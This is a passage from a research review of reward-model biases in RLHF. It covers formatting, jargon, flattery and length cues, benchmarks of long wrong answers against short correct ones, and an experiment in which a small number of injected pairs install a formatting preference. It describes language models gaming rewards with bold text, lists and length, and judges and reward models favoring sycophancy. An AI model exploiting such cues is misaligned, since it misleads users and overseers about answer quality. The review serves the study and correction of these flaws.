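For structure, people and reward models both chose the structured answer in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs. Comparing the reward models only with the label baseline of 65.5% could make it seem that training had turned a modest human preference into an extreme one.

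People probably chose the structured answer more often in the rewritten pairs because the two answers have nearly the same content and differ mainly in formatting. In a natural pair, the answer with the list may also be wrong or miss the point, and the labeler then picks the other one. The counting method also raised the rate, because the rewritten pairs use the majority vote of three judges. If each judge independently chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time, the majority would choose it 72.5% of the time. A majority rate of 89.5% corresponds to about 80% for one judge, so the rate for individual judges rose by about 15 points rather than 24.

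The models appear to exaggerate structure by 24 points compared with the preference labels, but they don't exaggerate it at all compared with people's judgments of pairs rewritten to isolate that cue. The second comparison is better here because people and models judged the same pairs. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues ran the models only on rewritten pairs, so their results don't show whether the models overrate structure in natural ones.

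For jargon, the results of the two comparisons are reversed. The models' 47.5% on rewritten pairs is below the label baseline of 54.4% but 27 points above the isolated-cue baseline. One would expect this if expert answers tend to contain technical terms and labelers reward the expertise. A reward model trained on those choices cannot learn that the same people would prefer the plain version of the same answer.

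### Flattery and agreement

If anything, the reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did. But Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose chatbots (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to act as judges, and these chose the flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Developers often use such chatbots to label preference data, so a reward model could still learn this excess preference for flattery from its labels.

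Reward models do have a problem with favoring users' factual errors. *One Bias After Another* tested five models on questions with known answers, keeping only those that a model got right by itself. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it between 24% and 63% of the time. This test needs no human baseline because a model should never favor the wrong answer. It measures agreement with a false claim, whereas the flattery in the rewritten pairs was mostly a matter of tone.

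How much people favor flattery may depend on the setting. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a company report on more than 100,000 comparisons collected up to June 2026, finds that people reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that the pooled choices still teach models to be sycophantic.

### Bold text, lists and emoji

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected answers containing a given format from seven open chatbots, removed the format, and counted how often a reward model preferred the original to the stripped copy. They used 200 pairs for each format. No people judged the pairs, and the researchers treated a 50% preference for the original as unbiased.

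One of the models, FsfairX, can be compared with the labels it was trained on, because its training data is a public collection of 700,000 pairs. The table shows what share of the preferred and rejected answers in that collection contain each format, and the model's choices on the edited pairs. "Affirmative" means an opening such as "Sure".

| Format | In preferred answers | In rejected answers | Model picks the answer with it |
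|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six rows, the model's preference has the same direction as the one in its labels, even where the difference in the labels is small, as with the slight disadvantage of exclamation marks. But the sizes of the preferences don't match. Bold text and lists are each about 1.4 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, yet the model picks bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%.

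These win rates are skews, which ignore the size of the margin, so they can't show that reward models exaggerate the preferences in the labels. Lists may have lower win rates than bold text only because removing a list changes more of the text, which lets other features affect the result. GPT-4 Turbo, which Zhang and colleagues tested as a judge, could call a tie and did so on 53% of the list pairs, whereas a reward model almost never gives two responses the same score.

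There does not seem to be a general answer for emoji. FsfairX penalized them, contrary to the common complaint that reward models favor them, and the labels it learned from also leaned against them. But GPT-4 Turbo favored emoji in 87% of pairs, counting ties as half, and Skywork-Critic, a model that writes out its judgments, favored them in 97%. In about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, emoji appeared in 0.73% of preferred answers and 0.62% of rejected ones, so people leaned toward them slightly if at all.

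Zephyr, a chatbot trained with DPO whose implied score can serve as a reward, also differs from its training labels on two cues, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistent with its training data. Exclamation marks are more common in the rejected answers of that data (24.0% against 22.5%), but Zephyr picked the answer with them 72% of the time. Bold text is more common in the preferred answers, but Zephyr picked the answer with it only 37.5% of the time. One possible source of these mismatches is preferences that the language model had before it saw any preference pairs, which the label counts would not reveal.

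### A hundred pairs can install a preference

Zhang and colleagues tested how training data affects a reward model's preference for a format. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with GPT-4 labels, and removed every pair containing the format. They then added a small number of pairs in which an answer with the format was preferred to the same answer without it, and trained reward models on the result. Without any added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs (0.14%) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 1,000 raised it to 79.5%. For bold text, adding about 500 pairs raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

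The list version won in every pair that carried information about lists, so a model that fit the labels perfectly would prefer it close to 100% of the time. The trained model fell short of that, so these numbers don't show a small preference in the labels growing into a large one. The share of these pairs in the whole dataset matters little when the other pairs carry no information about lists. The experiment does show that a small share of biased pairs can easily teach a reward model to favor a cue, whether those pairs come from an attacker or one careless data source. Deletion also failed to remove the preference for bold text entirely, as 57.5% is about two standard errors above 50%.

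### How sampling and training exploit format

A language model can add bold text to any answer much more easily than it can improve the content. Zhang and colleagues first tried best-of-n sampling with a reward model that had seen both kinds of added pairs. As n increased from 1 to 256, the share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The effect is limited because best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers that the language model already writes.

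The shares also rose with the baseline reward model, which was almost neutral about lists on the edited pairs. Perhaps this language model's better answers contain more lists. If so, a rise in formatting after RLHF does not prove that the reward model favors formatting.

Training moved the language model much further. The researchers started from a supervised model that seldom used bold text and compared three methods. Offline DPO samples answers from the starting model once, has the reward model rank them, and trains on the best and worst. Iterative online DPO splits the prompts into three rounds and draws each round's answers from the latest model. PPO has the reward model score new answers throughout training. The two DPO runs used the same number of reward-model queries. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's,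 with an adjustment for length.

| Language model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |

Offline DPO has few examples of bold text to learn from, since the starting model uses it in one answer out of 270. Online training removes this limit because each round makes bold answers more common. The reward model then has more of them to favor in the next round's samples, so the increase compounds.

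Formatting can also grow without the injected pairs. Zhang and colleagues list for reference an earlier project's iterative DPO run, which began from the same starting model but used a reward model trained on more data and without the injection. That run ended with bold text in 41.5% of answers. This suggests that most of the growth in formatting can happen while the language model trains, after the reward model is finished.

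Over the same training, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 tripled, while scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by less than four points. GPT-4, which judges the benchmark, favors bold text and lists. The benchmark adjusts only for length, so some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two solutions to a geometry problem, but chose the other after the researchers added bold type to it.

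### Newer reward models

The findings on length may not hold for newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* includes several from 2025, whose developers chose training data to avoid a preference for long answers. With 64 sampled answers per prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value over the five models, compared with 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model of Singhal and colleagues. The models and prompts differ, but the gap is wide. Some of the newer models penalize verbosity.

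The same researchers also tested hedging by putting a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" in front of an answer. All five models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. People may also prefer confident answers, and the test had no human judges, so it doesn't show whether the models favor confidence more than people do. It judged the models on correctness, so they should have preferred a hedged right answer to a wrong one.

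The researchers also found that scores vary with how much an answer reads like the output of a particular language model. They measured this by comparing the answer's probability under that model with its probability under nine others. The rank correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, and the resemblance was sometimes rewarded and sometimes penalized. This resemblance is harder to edit out than a bullet point because it doesn't depend on any single feature of the text.

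### Training against the cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair their reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial training examples that contradict an unwanted pattern. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the cue, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and left that answer labeled as rejected. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue. For structure and jargon, they mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena so that the training data would not differ too much from normal data.

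Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap in choice rates from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The cues fared differently:

| Cue | Change in how often models choose it (points) | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
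| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are distinguishable from zero. The intervals are probably somewhat too wide, since they treat the before and after results as separate samples even though both used the same test pairs. For length, the choice rate came much closer to the human rate, but disagreement hardly changed. That is plausible if the human majorities on length pairs are mostly noise, because a model can match the overall rate and still differ on individual pairs.

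The repair overcorrected for structure and sycophancy. In every training pair it added, the answer with the cue loses, so training lowers the cue's score even when the models didn't overvalue it. This helps with length, jargon and vagueness, which the models favored more than people did. But the models already favored structure as much as people did and sycophancy less, so the repair moved them away from the human rate on both, though the resulting rise in disagreement is within sampling error.

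Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on all three cues that they favored more than people did, adding 500 pairs for each cue. The models' choice rate fell from 60.1% to 45.2% for length, from 47.5% to just over 23% for jargon, and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. The rate for jargon ended close to the human rate of 20.9%, but the rate for length was still 11 points above the human rate. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test for reward models, fell by about 0.9% on average.

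GPT-4o generated both the test pairs and the added training pairs, using largely the same rewriting instructions. The reward models may therefore have learned to detect GPT-4o's way of inserting jargon, and it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to jargon that other models write unprompted. The method also always labels the response with the added cue as the worse one, whatever people would prefer. To train a reward model that favors lists only as much as people do, developers would have to collect human preferences on the rewritten pairs and train on those instead.

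## Do reward models prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones?

Reward models often prefer long wrong answers to short correct ones. The reward model that led one 2024 ranking chose an elaborate wrong answer over a plainer correct one in about two thirds of comparisons on general questions, and slightly more often in math and code. Some newer reward models do much better, but increasing model size alone has not fixed the problem.

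Testing reward models on questions with known answers rules out differences in taste as an explanation for why their choices differ from people's. Someone who asks a factual question may like a detailed reply, but not if it is false. This test is also stricter than comparing a reward model's choices with its training labels. If labelers missed the errors in their pairs, a reward model that reproduced their choices exactly would also fail. A failure shows that the score is a poor guide to correctness, but not that training exaggerated patterns in the labels.

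### Seven extra words

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, give an example about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. It illustrates quantum superposition, in which one system is in two states at once. A model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three answers:

| Answer | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: the cat illustrates superposition | 24 | 4.48 |
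| Wrong: the same sentence with "entanglement" instead | 24 | 4.47 |
| Wrong: the entanglement sentence plus a remark that quantum mechanics is paradoxical | 31 | 4.66 |

Entanglement is a link between particles, so the second and third answers are false. The margin of the short correct answer over the long wrong one splits into a part for correctness and a part for the extra words:

$$4.48 - 4.66 = \underbrace{(4.48 - 4.47)}_{\text{correctness: } +0.01} + \underbrace{(4.47 - 4.66)}_{\text{seven words: } -0.19} = -0.18.$$

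Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of −0.18 gives the correct answer a 45.5% chance of being preferred, so the reward model only slightly prefers the longer answer. That preference decides the comparison only because the reward model barely penalizes the error. A 0.2-point penalty would have put the correct answer first. Liu and colleagues chose this item as an illustration, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

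### Style for and against the correct answer

RM-Bench contains about 1,300 prompts on general chat, math, code and safety. In most benchmarks of the time, a strong language model wrote the better answer and a weak one wrote the worse, so a reward model could pick the better answer by recognizing the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues avoided this in chat, math and code by taking both answers from GPT-4o. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert a factual error into its own correct answer, and people checked both versions. For math and code, they sampled several answers and used known solutions or automatic tests to pick a correct one and an incorrect one. Each safety pair contains a refusal and an answer that complies, and the right choice depends on whether the request is really harmful.

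GPT-4o then wrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold. In chat, the concise answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351 to 489. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three (Easy), the same style in three (Normal) and the plainer style in three (Hard). One Hard comparison pairs a correct answer in detailed plain text with a wrong one in detailed Markdown, so Hard accuracy reflects formatting as well as length.

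The table shows the accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average of the nearly 40 models tested. Guessing would score 50%. The safety row is derived from the model's overall averages.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Math | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety | about 98% | about 96% | about 93% |

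Liu and colleagues emphasize the model's overall Hard accuracy of 46.6%, but the safety domain raises that average a lot. In the other three domains, Hard accuracy averages 31%. Style has little influence on safety comparisons because a refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ in nearly every sentence.

### A preference for style, or an error the model missed?

The Normal comparisons hold style fixed, so they show how well a reward model detects errors. In chat, the Skywork model picks the wrong answer 20% of the time when the styles match and 66% of the time when the wrong answer is more elaborate. Most of its failures in chat therefore come from style outweighing an error that the model can usually detect. In code, the rates are 43% and 69%, and the model fails mostly because it can barely tell working code from broken code. In math, the rates are 34% and 72%, so the effect of style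 is smaller than in chat but larger than in code.

A second check uses the Easy and Hard columns. If a reward model could not detect errors, it would pick the more elaborate answer equally often whether that answer was right or wrong, so its Easy and Hard accuracies would add to 100%. The Skywork model's accuracies add to 129% in chat, 116% in math and 107% in code, so its choices on code are close to what style alone would produce.

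These splits are approximate because the two causes interact. When the model gives an error a tiny penalty, as in the cat example, almost any preference for style will outweigh it. The detailed wrong answers in the chat pairs are also longer than the detailed correct ones, averaging 406 tokens against 351. A model that favors length would get some Normal comparisons wrong for that reason, so its error detection in chat may be better than 80%.

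High accuracy on Hard can also be misleading. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chatbot trained with DPO, scores 60% on Hard math, about twice the Skywork model's score. But it scores 52% on Normal math and 44% on Easy, so it mostly favors the plainer answer.

Two later benchmarks also hold most of the style fixed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers, so guessing scores 25%. In one part, only one of the four obeys a precise instruction that a short program can check, such as to answer without the letter "u". All four come from the same language model, to keep their general quality similar. Most of the leading reward models picked the right answer 35–55% of the time, and the best 66%.

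Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, made two copies of answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For every 1,000 tokens, they inserted a false statement into one copy and a similar true statement at the same place in the other. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, became less accurate as the answers grew longer, even though longer answers contained more errors. It missed errors in the middle most often. A Skywork reward model's accuracy varied less with length, but it did better on errors near the end. The test covered only one model of each kind, so it can't establish a general difference between LLM judges and reward models, but it shows that errors can be harder to detect in long answers even when both answers are equally long.

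### Polished answers to the wrong question

Another way to test style against correctness is to pair a correct answer with a well-written answer to a slightly different question. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) includes many such pairs in its Chat Hard section. FsfairX, the reward model that strongly favored bold text, ranked 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly but only 65.1% of the Chat Hard pairs. The best model in that early ranking reached 76.8% on Chat Hard.

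Reward models have since become much better at this task. In RewardBench 2's Focus subset, one answer addresses the prompt and three address altered versions of it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B picks the right one 98.4% of the time, but scores 84.6% on factual errors and 77.6% on math. The gap is plausible because a factual error may change a single word, while an off-topic answer differs from a good one throughout. Malik and colleagues found that reward models detect deliberately inserted errors more easily than errors that language models make on their own. Reward models may therefore do worse on natural errors than on RM-Bench's chat errors, which are all inserted.

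In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tried to train the weakness away. They wrote 80 test cases for six biases, in which the wrong answer has a feature that models tend to overrate. FsfairX got 7 of the 17 length cases right. They then built 8,504 training pairs whose rejected answers, mostly written by GPT-4, read well but contain serious errors. They trained a second model on these pairs and some of FsfairX's original data, and merged its weights with FsfairX's. The merged model got 14 of the 17 length cases right, and its accuracy on Chat Hard rose from 65.1% to 80.7%. It lost 2 points on ordinary chat, and its score on another bias, a preference for familiar facts, fell from 11 of 12 to 7 of 12, though the counts for both biases are small.

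Liu and colleagues tested both models on RM-Bench. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 18.6% to 39.3% and Normal accuracy from 72.1% to 80.7%, so the merged model seems to detect errors better. In math, Hard accuracy rose by 6 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 10 and Normal accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the model's preference for elaborate answers weakened but its error detection did not improve. In code, Hard accuracy fell from 37.6% to 27.0%. The benefit was mostly limited to chat, perhaps because the new training pairs came from general instructions.

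### Larger and newer reward models

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, ran RM-Bench on ten reward models, including their own. The table shows seven.

| Reward model | Parameters | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% |
| Athene-RM | 8 billion | 89.8% | 76.6% | 51.4% |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.4% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
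| Llama-3.1-Nemotron | 70 billion | 92.2% | 76.5% | 47.8% |
| INF-ORM | 70 billion | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| WildReward | 8 billion | 83.5% | 78.4% | 69.7% |

The two 70-billion-parameter models do well when styles match, but their accuracy drops by 38 to 44 points between Easy and Hard, compared with 25 points for ArmoRM. Larger models do not seem to be less influenced by style. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model in Liu and colleagues' earlier ranking reached only 56.1% on Hard. These figures are comparable only within one study, because InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% on Hard here and 50.7% in Liu and colleagues' tests, a 12-point gap that is larger than many of the differences in the table.

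Malik and colleagues compared sizes more cleanly by training Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as reward models on the same data. The larger model was better on factual errors (81.3% against 74.3%) and math (69.9% against 61.7%), but slightly worse on precise instructions and off-topic answers. They tried more training settings on small models, so the comparison may understate the benefit of size.

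Letting a model reason before it judges may help more than making it larger. On long math solutions, Huang and colleagues found that most reward models that output only a score were right about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can work through a solution in text, reached 90.2%. The correct and incorrect solutions averaged about 6,200 and 5,900 tokens, so length offered little help in telling them apart. This supports the view that score-only models fail on math and code largely because they cannot check the work. General-purpose chatbots are not necessarily better judges overall, since the score-only models often did as well or better on the other tasks.

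### Do the training labels reward verbose errors?

Training data has a large effect on how much style matters. Liu and colleagues tested four reward models that started from the same 13-billion-parameter language model and trained on 60,000 examples each, from different public datasets:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues | 69.2% | 61.4% | 49.7% |
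| Nectar | 61.5% | 55.5% | 45.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7% | 60.3% | 23.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 votes | 87.0% | 54.2% | 15.5% |

The Anthropic and Stack Exchange models detect errors about equally well when styles match, but their Hard accuracies are 26 points apart. This gap fits their training labels, which clearly favor longer answers in the Stack Exchange data but barely do in Anthropic's dialogues. Much of the preference for elaborate wrong answers therefore probably comes from the data rather than from reward learning in general.

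A reward model can learn to favor detail even if labelers judge every pair correctly, as in the example of the battle dates. It then fails when a benchmark makes the detailed answer wrong, especially because training on near-identical pairs gives it little signal about small errors. Park and colleagues suggest something similar for the models they tested. GPT-4, which tends to write at length, wrote most of the preferred answers in the training data, so the models learned to favor its style. In the researchers' own pairs, GPT-4 mostly wrote the losing answers instead.

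WildReward may be evidence that a different source of feedback helps. Peng and colleagues trained it on 186,000 real chatbot answers, judging each by the user's next message instead of having people compare two answers. They attribute its Hard accuracy of 69.7% to users complaining about long answers that are wrong. A user who tries out the advice may notice errors that a paid labeler would miss. But WildReward also uses a different training loss and a newer base model than its competitors, and the researchers did not test these explanations separately.

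## How much of RLHF's gain can a length-only reward reproduce?

In experiments from 2023, a reward that depended only on an answer's length improved a small language model about as much as a learned reward did, according to simulated judges. Picking the longest of several answers worked much worse on two of the three datasets, so length alone doesn't explain the result. Training runs from 2026 also kept nearly all of RLHF's gain without making answers longer.

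### Comparing answers of equal length

Singhal and colleagues ran the full RLHF pipeline on the WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD comparisons, starting from supervised versions of LLaMA 7B. PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

Because the reward models scored longer answers higher, PPO could have raised the reward just by writing longer answers of the same kind. To find out, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the trained model with the starting model inside each group. If group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers from both models, the gain at equal length is

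$$\text{non-length gain} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{start}}\right).$$

Suppose the starting model's 100-token answers average a reward of 0 and its 200-token answers average 1. If PPO only lengthens answers from 100 to 200 tokens, the average reward rises by 1 but the non-length gain is 0. The table shows the results for standard PPO, which uses a KL penalty of 0.04, and the non-length share when that penalty is tripled to 0.12.

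| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length gain | Non-length share | Share with stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because a length group can provide a comparison only if both models wrote answers of that length, and after standard PPO their answer lengths hardly overlapped. The stronger penalty keeps the lengths closer together, so 15% is probably the better estimate, though of a much smaller total gain (0.20). The Stack Exchange share may be high because the starting model's answers were already close to the 256-token limit, so there was little to gain from making them longer.

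The method also attributes to length any improvements that accompany longer answers. In one WebGPT example, the question was which mixture a strong magnet will separate. The starting model answered only "paper cups and plastic cups", which is wrong, while the trained model correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and then wrote a paragraph about all the options. Because these answers belong in different length groups, the correction would not count as non-length gain. A low share of non-length gain therefore means that the reward rose mostly along with length, but it is weak evidence about whether the answers improved.

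### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores both the prompt and the words of the answer:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The length-only reward is 1 at the target length $L$ and falls linearly as an answer gets shorter or longer. "A Long Way to Go" uses targets of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack Exchange and 120 for RLCD, values already found to lengthen answers without making them too long. A typical WebGPT answer from the starting model is 100 tokens long and earns 0.64.

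They added two controls. One kept the length-only reward but dropped the KL penalty. The other used no training and took the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model. They compared the methods using AlpacaFarm, in which 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models choose between two answers. The table shows average length and the win rate against the starting model on 500 prompts per dataset.

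| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| PPO, length-only, no KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

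The length-only reward comes within two points of the learned reward on every dataset. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a tie from a modest advantage for either reward. The table also compares each model only with the weak starting model, and two models can beat it equally often but still differ when judges compare them directly.

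### The gain is not only length

On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained with reinforcement learning on a length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. On RLCD, the longest samples were again longer (117 tokens against 98) and won less often (52% against 64%). If the benefit came only from added length, the longer answers should have won more often, so the training must have changed something else as well.

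Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helps a length-only reward work. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetitive text is unlikely under the starting model, so it incurs a larger penalty than adding relevant detail. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD became much longer and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%, neither reliably above 50%, which fits this explanation. Choosing the longest of eight samples may have a similar weakness, because an unusually long sample can be one in which the model rambled. On Stack Exchange, all four methods produced answers of about 250 tokens and won 57–59% of the time, so length may well be enough there.

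Preference labels can contain more than length even when a length-only reward matches the win rate of ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the reward model was much more accurate than always choosing the longer answer, so it had clearly learned something else, but this did not help the language model. One possible reason is that RLCD's losing answers were generated with instructions such as to be unhelpful. A reward model can learn to recognize deliberately unhelpful answers, but a language model that rarely writes them before RLHF has little to gain from avoiding them.

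### Do the judges favor length?

Singhal and colleagues warn that their simulated judges may themselves favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this bias on AlpacaEval before the benchmark had its length adjustment. The benchmark's baseline chatbot won 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to answer in as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise. Adding one sentence to the prompt therefore raised the win rate 14.3 points above 50%, slightly more than PPO's gains of 8 to 13 points.

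Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a logistic regression on the judge's choices. With the baseline fixed, the probability that model $m$ wins on instruction $x$ is

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{\text{sd}(\Delta\ell)}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right),$$

where $\theta_m$ represents the model's quality, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and $\gamma_x$ represents the difficulty of the instruction. The function tanh levels off, so a very large length difference counts little more than a large one. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero and averaging over the instructions predicts the win rate at equal length.

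After this correction, the detailed answers won 51.6% and the concise ones 41.9%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the human votes of Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, although this increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the ranking. This suggests that GPT-4, as a judge, rewards length more than people do, and that some of RLHF's apparent progress came from exploiting this. But the correction may go too far, because it also removes credit for useful information that takes space.

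If the judges favor longer answers, that bias would help every method that lengthens answers, including PPO with a learned reward, and could make learned and length-only rewards look more alike than they are. It can't easily explain why the length-only model beat the longest of eight samples, since those samples were longer than its answers.

### Other crude rewards

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried a reward that is almost as simple but compares each response with a good answer. BLEU, a formula from machine translation, measures the share of a text's short word sequences that also appear in a reference text. If the text is shorter than the reference, BLEU multiplies the score by a penalty, which is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, at half the reference's length. An answer that is too long also tends to lose points, since more of its word sequences go unmatched. BLEU therefore favors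 a target length, as the formula of Singhal and colleagues does, but its target differs from prompt to prompt.

On about 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, always choosing the longer answer matched the human vote 65.1% of the time. BLEU with five references written by language models reached 74.2%, and learned reward models with 8 and 27 billion parameters reached 76.7% and 77.6%. Chang and colleagues then trained language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks, judged by a language model. The random reward was a random number that did not depend on the answer.

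| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model (8 billion) | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU produced 89% of the learned reward's gain on the larger Qwen model, 61% on the smaller one, and slightly more than the learned reward on Llama. The random rewards produced no meaningful gain, so reinforcement learning doesn't improve a model with just any reward. This makes it less likely that Singhal and colleagues' length-only result was an accident of training, though they used different models and a different algorithm.

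Two co-authors who had not set up the comparison also judged 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of the larger Qwen model. The first rated the BLEU version at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% of pairs and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU version. The result is consistent with rough equality but doesn't establish it.

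Unlike length, BLEU depends on a reference that contains information about what a good answer says, so it isn't a surface cue in the same sense. When a very weak model wrote the reference, BLEU's agreement with human votes fell to 60.9%, lower than the agreement from always choosing the longer answer. BLEU's success shows that much of the benchmark gain doesn't require a learned reward, but not that learned rewards measure only superficial features.

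### Keeping the gain without the length

The length-only experiment tests whether length is sufficient for RLHF's gain. One can also test whether it is necessary by discouraging length during training and seeing what remains. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, multiply each answer's reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the average length of the answers sampled for the same prompt. At their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

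Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, keep the reward unchanged and adjust how strongly training reinforces each answer. Answers that the reward model scores above the group's average get a bonus if they are shorter than the other above-average answers, so a bad answer gains nothing from being short. Both teams used the same 2025 reward model, from the Skywork series. The table gives scores and average tokens per answer. Weng and colleagues' figures are averages over three benchmarks and include the tokens a model uses to reason before answering.

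| Study and model | Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Weng and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 20.5 (3,792) | 32.0 (4,207) | 32.3 (2,845) |
| Weng and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.0 (6,571) | 60.3 (7,199) | 60.0 (4,904) |

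Li and colleagues' Qwen3-8B gained slightly more than under ordinary training, and its responses ended up no longer than before training. Both of Weng and colleagues' models kept at least 98% of the gain while writing about 25% less than the starting model. Most of the gain in these runs did not depend on longer responses. But when Weng and colleagues tried Li and colleagues' method at a similar reduction in length, it kept only 70–76% of the gain.

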